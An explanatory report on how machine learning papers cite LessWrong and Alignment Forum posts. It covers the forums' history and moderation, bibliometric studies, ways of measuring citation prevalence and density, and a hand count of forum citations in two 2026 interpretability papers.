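# How machine learning papers cite LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts

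## The two forums and how papers come to cite them

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are linked websites where people publish and discuss research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers and users intend. LessWrong opened in 2009 and the Alignment Forum in 2018. Authors publish posts rather than journal articles, readers vote and comment on them, and each post stays at its web address. Many ideas that machine learning researchers now use first appeared in these posts. Papers that use those ideas sometimes cite the post, sometimes a later paper and sometimes nothing.

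Much of the recent writing on both sites is about language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains such a model further on human judgments of its answers. Posts also often discuss mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute. One of its methods, the logit lens, comes from a 2020 LessWrong post and reads a language model's intermediate layers as if they were its final output.

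### Who may post, and where

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2006. According to a short history on the EA Forum, a neighbouring discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and seeded it with his old blog posts, activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak by 2015, and a full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017. The site's declared subject was human rationality. Yudkowsky, who had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, brought AI to it as a topic.

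Anyone can open a LessWrong account, and *LessWrong FAQ* (Ruby, 2019) welcomes posts on practically any topic. But according to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, moderators read every new user's first post and first comment before either goes live, and they hold newcomers who write about AI to a higher standard than other newcomers.

The Alignment Forum is much harder to enter than LessWrong. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, a site for one highly technical strand of alignment theory. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018) says the site was kept separate because a semi-private forum best met some of alignment researchers' needs. The EA Forum dates the beta to 10 July 2018 and the launch to 29 October. Habryka's launch post, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), gives a rather different goal, which was to make it easier for new people to start on technical alignment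 research.

The developers tried to serve both goals by joining the two sites, which share accounts and a database. Whatever a member posts on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong. Anyone may comment on the LessWrong copy, but only members may comment on the Alignment Forum itself. A LessWrong post reaches the Alignment Forum only if a member or an administrator promotes it.

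According to the forum's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, it had about 50 to 100 members, the same range as at the launch. By then several hundred researchers had contributed roughly two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, so many of them must have come in by promotion. Since August 2021 outsiders have also been able to submit posts directly. On the *AF Non Member Submission Success* page, they are promised a decision within three days, and the post is public on LessWrong in the meantime. Membership remains close to invitation-only. In the thread *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator said that the team hardly ever accepts applications and consults them only when it plans a round of invitations.

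Anyone counting citations will often find the same text at two URLs, one on each site. "Forum post" here means a post on either site, including posts that appear on both.

### What votes and comments check

An upvote on LessWrong means "I want to see more of this", according to the *LessWrong FAQ*. Each user has a running total of votes received, called karma, and votes from users with more karma count for more. Readers can register agreement separately from approval on comments, but not on posts. A post's score therefore reflects how much the people who happened to read it liked having it on the site, and they can vote without checking a proof or rerunning an experiment.

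Alignment Forum karma is counted separately from LessWrong karma and comes from a smaller, more specialised group of voters. It is probably better evidence of what researchers think, although voters on both forums are answering the same question.

The Alignment Forum's founders saw the forum as a substitute for journals. Their FAQ lists "distributed rating of quality" among the advantages of a forum and calls it "peer review" (the quotation marks are the FAQ's). That term is generous, because in journal or conference review an editor assigns readers, the readers write reports, and somebody can refuse to publish. On the forums, nobody has to read a post closely, and the reading happens after publication. Commenters find real errors, sometimes within hours, but an author doesn't have to answer them, and authors with enough karma can delete comments on their own posts. Anyone who follows a citation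 to a forum post has to read the comments to learn whether the claim withstood criticism.

### How machine learning papers get published

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The three largest general ones are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). A paper typically goes to three or more reviewers, who do not officially know who wrote it. They score it and write reports, the authors reply, and a more senior reviewer recommends acceptance or rejection. Workshops are smaller meetings held alongside the conferences. Their reviewers examine papers less closely, and many workshops produce no formal proceedings.

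The authors usually post the paper on arXiv, a free online archive, before or during conference review. A paper posted publicly before or without peer review is called a preprint. If the conference rejects the paper, the preprint stays up and other researchers keep citing it.

arXiv's moderators look at whether a submission is on topic and resembles a research paper, and a first-time author may need an endorsement from an established one. They do not referee the argument. Even so, they turn things away. In 2022 Neel Nanda tried to submit the forum post that he and Tom Lieberum had written on grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data. By Nanda's account arXiv rejected it twice, first as a printout of the web page and then in LaTeX, the typesetting system that the field uses. A reworked version with more co-authors got through peer review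 at ICLR the following year.

Preprints and forum posts, like company reports and blogs, are grey literature, meaning research writing issued outside peer-reviewed journals and conferences. A preprint differs from a forum post mostly in form. arXiv keeps every numbered version of a paper, whereas a forum author can edit a post after someone has cited it, or move it back to drafts. Forum posts also vary more. A user who answered the question *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source* suggested treating some posts like primary sources, others like unreviewed papers and others like textbook chapters, depending on the author and on how settled the claims are. That seems right, so a reader can infer very little about the quality of a source from the site's name in a reference list.

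Posts have also been inconvenient to cite. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* says that its author knew of no easy support for citing them in January 2023. *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform* asks for a tool that would export posts in BibTeX, the field's standard reference format, and blames the lack of one for part of the neglect of forum research in policy reports, though this is a guess without data. Meanwhile, some alignment researchers have returned to the older journal model with the planned Alignment Journal, which is to have an editorial board drawn from the field.

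### One idea in two citable forms

Goodhart's law, which goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. On 30 December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, published a post on LessWrong called "Goodhart Taxonomy", in which he argued that at least four different mechanisms go by that name. He illustrated them with height as a proxy for skill at basketball:

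- Regressional: selecting on the proxy also selects for the gap between proxy and goal. A random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player of six foot three.
- Extremal: at extreme values of the proxy the usual relationship no longer holds. The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal are correlated, but acting on one does not move the other. Practising basketball will not make anyone taller.
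- Adversarial: other people learn what the proxy is and game it. Hopeful players lie about their height.

Manheim, who had also written about Goodhart's law, replied under the post that he thought the dynamics were more complex than it described, and suggested they get in touch about formalising some of it. The paper came out three months later. In MIRI's *New paper* (2018), Garrabrant announced it as a more detailed write-up of his taxonomy.

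The core is the same in both. The post writes the regressional case as U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V the goal and X noise. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, write M = G + normal(μ, σ²), with M for the metric and G for the goal, and add an explicit selection rule: the decision-maker keeps only those states whose M is at least some threshold c. The effect is easy to work out in a simple case. If G and the noise are independent and both are normal with mean zero, the expected value of the goal, given a score of m, is

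E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + σ²).

With equal variances, that is m/2. An option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and the shortfall grows with the score even though the metric is unbiased.

The paper goes further than the post by splitting the extremal type into two cases, the causal type into three and the adversarial type into four, with causal diagrams and small models for many of them. But it leaves out the post's advice on mitigating each type. For the extremal type, for example, Garrabrant recommends choosing an option with a high proxy score, but not so high that the option lies far outside the conditions under which the proxy was learned. Later authors should therefore cite the paper for the subtypes and the post for the mitigation advice.

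Manheim said in 2022 that the discussion around the post took perhaps fifty hours. He, Garrabrant and several helpers spent about a hundred more turning the post into a paper, working on the points where Manheim disagreed, the LaTeX, the diagrams and the polishing. Manheim also helped convert a forum post by Issa Rice, who guessed that writing it took under 20 hours and logged 89 hours for the conversion. The Goodhart paper drew 7 citations in its first year and 50 more by 2022. It is unclear how many of those 57 papers would have cited the post alone, but Manheim thought the exposure well worth the work.

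Despite the hundred hours of work, Manheim and Garrabrant never submitted the paper to a journal, so citing it on arXiv is citing grey literature, just as citing the post would be. The closest thing to a referee's report is on the forum. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and that the regressional type is hardly what Goodhart's original law was about. Manheim and Garrabrant concede something close to the second point in a footnote, which says that their categories do not match the original discussions.

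### Four ways a paper can relate to a post

A forum citation is an entry in a paper's reference list, or a footnote link, that points to a forum post. Manheim and Garrabrant's paper has two. The first, to "Goodhart Taxonomy", is partly a self-citation. The second is to Gregory Lewis's 2014 LessWrong post "Why the tails come apart", which the paper cites as another name for the regressional effect. This second citation is better evidence that people cite forum posts they didn't write.

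Other papers cite a preprint or published paper that reworks a forum post, usually written by the same people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) studies what happens when a language model is optimised too hard against an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. It organises part of its discussion around the four types of Goodhart's law and cites Manheim and Garrabrant's paper for them. The idea began on LessWrong, but a search for citations to the forum post would miss this use.

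Authors also mention ideas without citing a source. The Goodhart paper names the Lucas critique, an idea from economics, without a reference. A machine learning paper would be doing the same to Garrabrant if it used his term "regressional Goodhart" without a citation. Authors tend to do this once a term is in common use, not necessarily to hide where it came from.

Finally, authors can reach an idea on their own. Campbell's law, from social science, makes nearly the same point as Goodhart's law, and the two are usually thought to have been developed independently in the 1970s. A forum antecedent is a dated forum post that states an idea or result before a paper does, whether or not the paper cites it. An antecedent establishes priority but doesn't prove that the paper's authors had read it, and readers can't tell from a reference list alone whether an author left out a source or never saw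 it.

Searching reference lists for forum addresses finds only the first of these relations, direct citation, and can miss some of those citations. The Goodhart paper gives the address of Garrabrant's post as lesserwrong.com, an early home of the relaunched site, so a search for "lesswrong.com" misses it. Counts also differ in their unit. Prevalence is the share of papers in a sample that contain at least one forum citation, and density is forum citations as a share of all references in the sample. The Goodhart paper would add one paper to the count for prevalence and two citations to the count for density. Neither measure captures citation function, the purpose a citation serves in the text. Garrabrant's post supplies the whole framework of the Goodhart paper and Lewis's supplies an alternative name, but each counts as one reference.

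## What bibliometric studies have counted and left out

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a count of machine learning papers that link to lesswrong.com or alignmentforum.org. Researchers have used bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and their citations, to measure how fast AI safety grows as a field, who writes the papers and which topics they cover. One group had thousands of forum posts and hundreds of alignment papers in the same dataset, but didn't report which papers cited which posts.

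### Maps of the field

For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) downloaded the posts on both forums in March 2022, leaving out meetup announcements. They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 28,259 from LessWrong (28,252 according to a table in the same paper) and 707 alignment papers from arXiv. The LessWrong posts served only as a baseline. The researchers sorted the Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers into five clusters, using titles and abstracts or opening paragraphs. Theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work on arXiv. If that split is real, researchers who want to credit the theory behind an experimental paper may have only a forum post to cite.

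To train a classifier that picks out alignment papers, the group used 1,679 further arXiv papers cited by the 707 as examples of other AI research. They followed citations only between arXiv papers, so they missed any citation from the 707 to a forum post. The dataset is public, and someone could still match the papers to the posts, though only up to 2022.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, started from peer-reviewed work instead. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Web of Science and Scopus, two commercial citation indexes, and closed the search on 1 November 2023 with 2,666 records. They found 117 more by snowball sampling, which here meant following citations outwards from 11 influential papers. After screening and reading, 383 papers remained. They name the absence of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as a limitation, and say that a truly comprehensive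 analysis would examine what people write there. Such an analysis would study the posts themselves. To count how often peer-reviewed papers cite posts, a researcher could start with the reference lists of the 383 papers.

The answer would depend heavily on what counts as a safety paper. The largest group in their sample deals with noise and outliers, such as classifiers trained on wrongly labelled data, a topic far from the forums' usual subjects. A sample like Kirchner's 707 would probably show more forum citations, even if no author changed how they cite.

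A 2026 analysis of the main machine learning conferences had the most suitable material for counting citations to forum posts. Its team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety, and the yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The team also retrieved the full text of about 2,300 safety papers, but searched only the front matter and acknowledgments, looking for the names of safety organisations and funders. For future work, they propose studying citation networks, for example to see whether papers from safety organisations cite independent ones. They separately suggest adding forum posts to the data. Doing both would provide the missing count of how often these papers cite forum posts.

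In an early study, *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019. About 88% of the results were conference papers and journal articles. The researchers remarked that many interesting ideas in the field appear only in blogs and the comments under them, which makes others more likely to reinvent those ideas. They had no data on either point, and the study is now mainly of historical interest.

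Newer tools still have trouble covering forum posts. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that started from about 350 papers. The author gathered roughly 8,000 papers that cite at least three of those 350, then had Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, pick out the ones about safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, and the author concedes that the method underrepresents blog posts and anything else that isn't on arXiv. In the LessWrong thread about the project, the author reports having found no good systematic way to include posts.

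### Counts of links and of blog citations

Other researchers have counted links in papers without looking specifically for links to the forums. *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) covers 1,062,586 arXiv papers from 2011 to 2021 in computer science, physics and mathematics. Of these, 199,102 (18.7%) contain links, with 598,577 link mentions in total. The study sorts the links into data, methods and supplementary material, and measures how far a few web domains dominate the first two groups. Links to forum posts would presumably be in the supplementary group, which makes up 40.3% of the total. Sorting that group by domain would be an easy way to get a first estimate of how often these papers link to the forums.

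Researchers can also count citations to blogs directly. The London School of Economics runs several academic blogs, and LSE (2017) used Scopus to chart the growth in citations to them from 2011 to 2016. Editors select and revise the contributions to those blogs, so the figures are weak evidence of how academics treat unedited posts, but the same kind of search could work for a forum.

A one-time analysis from late 2023, mentioned in the answer to a user's question, *Is there a place to find the most cited LW articles*, ranks LessWrong posts by the number of links from other LessWrong posts. A post can rank high on that list because it coined a term used on the site, even if no paper has ever cited it.

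### Prevalence and density

Suppose a sample contains n papers, and paper i has rᵢ references, of which fᵢ are forum citations. Then:

Prevalence = (number of papers with fᵢ ≥ 1) / n

Density = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

Prevalence, the share of papers that cite at least one forum post, and density, the share of references that are to forum posts, can rank two samples in opposite orders. In an invented sample of ten papers, one long survey has 60 forum citations among its 600 references, and the other nine papers have 40 references each and no forum citations. Prevalence is 1/10, or 10%, and density is 60/(600 + 360), or 6.25%. In a second invented sample, ten papers have 96 references each, exactly one of them to a forum post. The total is again 960 references, but prevalence is 100% and density is 10/960, or about 1%.

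Density weights each paper by the length of its reference list. In the first sample, the survey contains 62.5% of all references and every forum citation, so both measures would fall to zero without it. Prevalence is better for judging whether authors commonly cite forum posts, while density is better for judging how much of the cited literature consists of posts. A study that reports density should also report how much of it comes from the longest papers.

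### Where counts go wrong

The reference list of Kirchner and colleagues is a good test for any counting method. A reader will find eight forum posts among its 54 entries (15%). Three of the eight give "Alignment Forum" as the venue and no web address. The other five give addresses, but the text extracted from the PDF has spaces inside them. A search of the list for "lesswrong.com" or "alignmentforum.org" therefore misses all eight posts and finds only an entry for the Alignment Forum's home page. Searching for the names of the sites, with allowance for spaces and line breaks, finds all eight posts, plus the home page, which a reader has to discard. The entry for Yudkowsky's "The Rocket Alignment Problem" is still doubtful because it gives neither a venue nor an address, so somebody has to look up where it appeared.

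Web addresses in papers are often broken across lines or hidden behind clickable text. In *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents*, Obadage, Salsabil and colleagues (2026) recorded by hand the 2,338 distinct addresses in 200 arXiv papers and tested how many software could recover. Searching the plain text found 24%. Adding the link layer, the part of a PDF that makes words clickable, raised this to 81%, and adding the LaTeX source files raised it to 88%. About 18% of the addresses ran over a line break. A search that needs only the domain, not the complete address, should do somewhat better, because a break near the end of an address leaves the domain intact. It will still miss an address that exists only behind a clickable title. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, recovered only 38% of the addresses, and 47% of those it returned were not in the PDF.

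Counts of reference lists also miss citations in footnotes, which held 11.8% of the addresses in the same benchmark. A careful count includes footnote links to posts, but the denominator of density then has to include the other sources cited in footnotes too, or the density will be too high.

Some errors affect which post or author gets credit. Kirchner and colleagues summarised their study in a forum post, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, which is on both the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, with the same identifier in both addresses. A ranking by web address would list it as two posts and split its citations between them. Counting by identifier avoids this error, which doesn't affect prevalence and affects density only when one paper lists both copies. Authors' names are even less reliable than web addresses. The reference list of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards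 Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives "Alignment Forum" as the author of a 2022 post, so a tally by author would credit the website instead of whoever wrote the post.

When a forum post also has a paper version, it is unclear whether citing the paper counts as citing the post. According to the forum summary, people who use the dataset should cite the manuscript. A search for forum addresses will miss users who do this, as it misses those who cite the Goodhart paper. StampyAI, the volunteer project that now maintains the dataset, links to both the paper and the LessWrong post. Direct citations of the post and citations of its paper version are best reported separately, because the first bear on the citing of unreviewed posts and the second on the influence of ideas that began on the forums.

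Citation databases would save much of this work if they covered posts properly. According to Borrego and Urbano's *OpenAlex* (2025), the free database of that name drops any reference to a document it doesn't index. In one of their examples, an article has nine references and its OpenAlex record has five. Web of Science and Scopus keep references to unindexed documents as secondary entries, which searchers can still identify as citations. This presumably made the LSE count possible. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which compares 438 academic with 255 corporate papers on safety and reliability, draws on OpenAlex and scraped data. Extending it to forum citations would require checking the papers themselves wherever OpenAlex doesn't index the post.

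Citation counts differ between databases even for ordinary papers. *Who is leading in AI?*, a 2023 comparison of companies' research, matched 42,255 publications across two databases and found that Semantic Scholar gave on average about 1.9 times as many citations as OpenAlex. Google Scholar lists some forum pages, but its coverage has been patchy. A commenter on *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* found only about 48 links from the EA Forum in the index, and other users noticed wrong titles. The owner of gwern.net, commenting on *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, described getting his pages listed by adding a few HTML tags for title, author and date, so the obstacle is partly page design. Poor indexing may also discourage authors from citing posts.

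### How much a small sample can bear

Because automatic methods fail so often, the most dependable count at present is a person reading reference lists, and a person can read only so many. Suppose 6 papers in a random sample of 20 cite at least one forum post. The observed prevalence is p = 0.30. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion in a small sample, is

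[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For n = 20 it runs from about 15% to 52%. The sample would rule out the claim that hardly any papers cite the forums, and also the claim that most of them clearly do, but it couldn't distinguish one paper in five from one in two.

Comparisons between groups are weaker still. If 10 of 20 papers from a second group cite a post, the interval for that group is about 30% to 70%, which overlaps widely with the first group's interval. If none of the 20 papers cited a post, that would still be compatible with a prevalence of up to 16%. If 60 of 200 papers cite a post, the share is again 30%, but the interval narrows to 24–37%.

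These intervals are valid only if the papers are a random sample from a defined population. If someone picks well-known papers, or papers likely to cite the forums, the formula still gives an interval, but it doesn't apply to the field as a whole. The protocol in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is sounder on this point because it calls for a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers across four areas: RLHF, safety evaluation, mechanistic interpretability and robustness. Two people code each paper for five yes-or-no markers of research practice and report how well they agree. Adding a sixth marker, for whether the paper cites a forum post, would take little extra work and would produce a usable estimate of how common these citations are.

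Density requires a different method because citations in the same paper are not independent. A single survey of the forums can add 60 citations. Obadage and colleagues handle this for their own measures by resampling whole papers. They draw as many papers as the sample contains, allowing repeats, recompute the figure, and repeat the process thousands of times. In the invented sample with the single survey, the density would be zero in about 35% of the resamples, because the chance of never drawing the survey in ten tries is 0.9¹⁰. When the survey is drawn twice, the density is 120/1,520, or nearly 8%.

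## Forum citations in company and university papers

A hand count made for this report in October 2026 covers two papers from that year, both on mechanistic interpretability. Three of the 76 references in the paper from an independent research group are to forum posts, compared with none of the 52 in the paper from two universities. The count includes no paper from a frontier AI company and none on training with human preferences, so it can't show whether companies cite the forums more than universities do, or whether the two subfields differ. But the two papers are similar enough in topic and sources that comparing them tests some of the obvious explanations for why forum citations vary.

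### How the count works

The plan is to sample six papers from 2025 or 2026. Frontier AI companies, universities, and independent or nonprofit groups would each contribute one paper on mechanistic interpretability and one on training with human preferences. The sample would exclude surveys and position papers. Whoever counts the citations should choose each paper before looking at its references, so that interesting references don't influence the choice.

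The choice of papers did not fully follow that rule. The university paper was the first all-university paper from 2026 in the results of a single arXiv search, but the restriction to 2026 came after the results were visible and excluded a 2025 paper that ranked higher. The search results also showed fragments of both reference lists. None of the fragments contained a forum post, so they gave no hint of the outcome. The choice still wasn't blind, and both papers are best treated as convenience picks.

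In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora, Wu and two colleagues, all at the independent research group Transluce, look for circuits, small sets of a network's parts that together produce a particular behaviour. Many researchers had thought single neurons unsuitable as the parts of a circuit, because one neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things, so they used sparse autoencoders instead. These are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a much larger set of features, only a few of them active at once. Arora and colleagues find that neurons work about as well. Reading the neurons' activity before a layer's last step, rather than after, made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of scoring each neuron's influence closed most of the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

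Li and Subramani (2026) support studying neurons by citing Arora and colleagues, whose paper cites forum posts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests whether a circuit recurs across examples of the same task and whether it is specific to that task. Circuits built from large components mostly recur. In the main setting, parts shared by at least half of the examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. But under the same method, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Circuits built from single neurons are much more specific to their task, but the median share of recurring parts falls to 3.9%.

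| Paper | Group | References | Forum citations | Posts cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Independent | 76 | 3 | Chan and colleagues, "Causal scrubbing" (2022); Cotra, "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover" (2022); Gurnee, "SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological" (2024) |
| Li and Subramani | University | 52 | 0 | None |

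Forum posts make up 3.9% of the reference list in the one paper from an independent group and 0% in the one university paper. The share across both lists is 2.3%. These figures exclude footnotes.

The figures also apply only to the versions of the papers counted here. Li and Subramani first posted their paper in May 2026, but the reference list counted here includes a conference paper from July, so they have revised it since. A later revision could add a forum post or drop other references, so anyone repeating the count should note which version they read.

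All three forum entries in Arora and colleagues' reference list give "AI Alignment Forum" as the venue, but the link for Cotra's post goes to LessWrong, so a search for alignmentforum.org would miss it.

This one paper is enough to show that the practice exists and that a paper citing three forum posts can pass review at a major conference. A few more papers would give some idea of how widely the practice varies, but neither the planned six papers nor an extended sample of ten could establish a rate for the field. If five of ten papers cited a post, the 95% interval would run from about 24% to 76%, even for a random sample.

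With one paper in each cell, a researcher can't separate an institution's habits from those of the few people who wrote the paper. To compare groups, a researcher would need about 40 papers in each group for an 80% chance of distinguishing a prevalence of 20% from one of 50%.

### Papers with mixed affiliations

Many papers have authors at more than one kind of institution. A paper belongs to a group if every author lists an affiliation in that group, even if some also list another. For example, one paper's four authors all list Transluce, so it counts as independent, even though two of them also list Stanford University.

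The count excludes *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) because Dhor and Chen do not belong to the same group. Dhor works at an academic institute in Bhopal, and Chen works at IBM Research. Even if both worked at IBM, including the paper would depend on whether IBM is considered a frontier AI company.

Authors also change jobs. According to a footnote in Li and Subramani's paper, one author did the work at Carnegie Mellon but now lists Northeastern. Both are universities, so the move makes no difference here. If a student had since joined a company, the place where they did the work would be the better guide to the citing habits around them.

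The rule can't classify papers that list no affiliations, such as *Sparse Transformer* by Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026). To test whether interpretability methods recover a model's working parts, they built a small language model whose parts are known in advance. For each known part, they find the closest match that a method has learned, then average the similarity over all the parts. They credit this measure partly to Sharkey and colleagues (2022), probably an Alignment Forum report on sparse autoencoders. If so, the rule leaves out a paper that uses a forum post for its method. Looking up where the authors work would be better than dropping such papers.

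Other rules give noticeably different results. If each author counts for a quarter of Arora and colleagues' paper, and authors with two affiliations split their quarter evenly, the paper is three-quarters independent and one-quarter university. The university sample grows to 1.25 papers, of which 0.25 cites a forum post, so university prevalence rises from 0% to 20% and density from 0% to about 1%. A stricter rule that admitted only papers whose authors all list the same kind of institution would remove the Transluce paper, which contains every forum citation in the count.

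With so few papers, the choice of rule can change the result as much as any real difference between institutions. In a larger count, the simplest solution would be to report mixed papers as a separate group.

### Why one paper cites posts and the other does not

None of the four authors at Transluce wrote any of the three posts they cite, unlike Garrabrant, who cited his own forum writing in the Goodhart paper. However, one of the four, Jacob Steinhardt, co-wrote a well-known 2023 paper on circuits with Buck Shlegeris, who wrote one of the posts, "Causal scrubbing", with seven others. Steinhardt may have learned of the post through Shlegeris, but it was also public.

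Li and Subramani knew the work of people who write on the forums, but they cite these people's papers and none of their posts. Neel Nanda, co-author of the grokking post that arXiv rejected, is an author on 8 of their 52 references (15%) and on 12 of the 76 in Arora and colleagues' list (16%). Li and Subramani also cite papers co-written by Shlegeris, by Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another author of "Causal scrubbing", and by Wes Gurnee, who wrote the post on reconstruction errors.

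The habits of the subfield don't explain the difference either, because both papers study circuits in language models and use some of the same methods to find them. They also draw on much the same core literature, with 23 of the 52 works that Li and Subramani cite also appearing in the other paper's reference list. Mechanistic interpretability papers may well cite the forums more than papers in other subfields do, but a paper in the subfield won't necessarily cite them at all.

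Each paper's argument seems to matter more. Arora and colleagues begin with the need to oversee AI systems and ensure their safety, and they cite Cotra's post there, along with a paper by Richard Ngo and others. Li and Subramani begin with the difficulty of finding out which computations inside a network produce good performance. They make no general case about the dangers of AI at that point, so they don't need to cite Cotra.

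Gurnee's post fits a similar pattern. Both papers discuss the faults of sparse autoencoders, including the tendency of one feature to split into several. Arora and colleagues add that autoencoders reproduce a model's activity imperfectly and leave errors that nobody can interpret, citing Gurnee and a later preprint. Li and Subramani don't raise that problem but emphasise that the features may be inconsistent, citing a 2026 conference paper.

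"Causal scrubbing" is the hardest of the three to explain by topic. Arora and colleagues cite it in a list of nine works on intervening in a model's internals and measuring the effect. In the comparable passage, Li and Subramani cite only three works on activation patching, one kind of intervention. A fuller review of earlier research has more room for forum posts, but each one is less important to the argument.

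Li and Subramani may also be more careful to cite the reviewed version of a source. Three works appear in both lists in different forms:

- the paper that introduced sparse autoencoders to many readers under the title "Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable features in language models"
- a paper on the splitting and absorption of features
- the paper on RelP, a method for scoring the influence of a network's parts

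Arora and colleagues cite all three as preprints, while Li and Subramani cite the conference or workshop versions. The difference may be partly due to timing, since Arora and colleagues posted their paper first, in January 2026. But if Li and Subramani deliberately cite reviewed versions, they would tend to leave out forum posts whenever a reviewed version exists.

The difference may be partly luck. If three forum citations were placed at random among the 128 entries in the two lists, all three would land in the longer list about 21% of the time. Real citations aren't placed at random, but the calculation shows that 3 versus 0 is weak evidence of a real difference.

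Preference training might look quite different, although much depends on which paper fills the university cell. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025), from the Politecnico di Milano, came up first, but the count does not include its reference list. Its method is meant to train a model well with fewer human judgments. It estimates how unsure the model is about people's preferences and uses that to choose which pairs of answers to ask about next. The paper's opening example is tuning a car's suspension, where a driver can say which ride is more comfortable but can't write down a formula for comfort.

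Most of the earlier work that Cercola and colleagues discuss comes from optimisation and reinforcement learning, which have their own conferences and journals. A paper on how chatbots learn to flatter their users would also count as preference-training research, but forum posts are much more relevant to it. If a count found fewer forum citations in preference training than in interpretability, the reason might be that the preference-training sample included more engineering papers. Whether a paper discusses AI safety would probably explain more of the difference in forum citations than the training method it studies.

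### Company research published on the web

Some company researchers publish on their employer's website. Anthropic's interpretability researchers put long papers on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where they face no conference page limit or reviewers. They could therefore cite forum posts without worrying about how a reviewer would react. If this explanation is right, company papers on the web should cite more posts than conference papers do.

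Neither of the papers in the count can test that prediction for companies, but they are evidence against a stronger version of it, in which peer review keeps forum posts out of reference lists. Arora and colleagues' paper went through review at ICML and still cites three posts, while Li and Subramani's paper, which doesn't list a conference, cites none. Page limits are also a weak reason to drop a citation, because machine learning conferences generally don't count references toward the limit, and an extra citation takes up only a few words in the main text.

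Each paper cites five entries from Anthropic's web publication, the Transformer Circuits Thread, which make up 6.6% of Arora and colleagues' references and 9.6% of Li and Subramani's. So Li and Subramani don't avoid unreviewed web research, even though they cite nothing from the forums. They may have needed the Anthropic papers more than forum posts, since the Anthropic papers introduced several of the concepts they use.

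A paper's form of publication can also change. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), in which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extract features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, first appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024, and Arora and colleagues cite it from there. It has been on arXiv since May 2026, so later authors can cite it as a preprint. A count that sorts papers by where they appeared could therefore classify it differently today than it would have in 2025.

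The effect of conference review could be tested with company research that appeared first on the web and later at a conference. If reviewers or page limits discourage forum citations, some posts cited in the web version should be missing from the conference version. Comparing the references of the web and arXiv versions would reveal little about this effect, because neither version goes through a conference. Comparing whole groups of web and conference papers would be less convincing than comparing two versions of the same paper, since the groups may also differ in topic and authors.

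Company papers may also cite forum posts because some of the same people write both. Gurnee published his post in 2024 and co-authored two papers on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, so a company paper that cites his post might be citing a colleague's work. To separate this effect from that of publishing on the web, researchers counting company papers should record whether the author of each cited post also wrote the paper, worked at the same company at the time, or had no visible connection to it.

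## Forum posts compared with other unreviewed sources

Besides forum posts, machine learning papers cite other work that no outside referee has approved, including preprints, company research pages such as the Transformer Circuits Thread, personal blogs, software documentation and system cards. In a system card, an AI company describes a new model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. The table gives the typical case for each kind of source, though individual sources vary a lot.

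| Source | Who checks it | Can it change after citation? | Methods and data | Usual citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Moderators screen newcomers; readers may comment | Yes, the author can edit or withdraw it | Up to the author | Reference naming the site, or a footnote link |
| arXiv preprint | Moderators check topic and form | Yes, but earlier versions stay online | Usually full methods, often code | Reference with an arXiv number |
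| Company research page | Mostly colleagues | Yes, the company controls the page | Often long methods, but the model may be closed | Reference with the page or series as venue |
| System card | Company staff, sometimes outside testers | Yes, the company can revise it | Test results, often too little detail to repeat them | Reference with the company as author |
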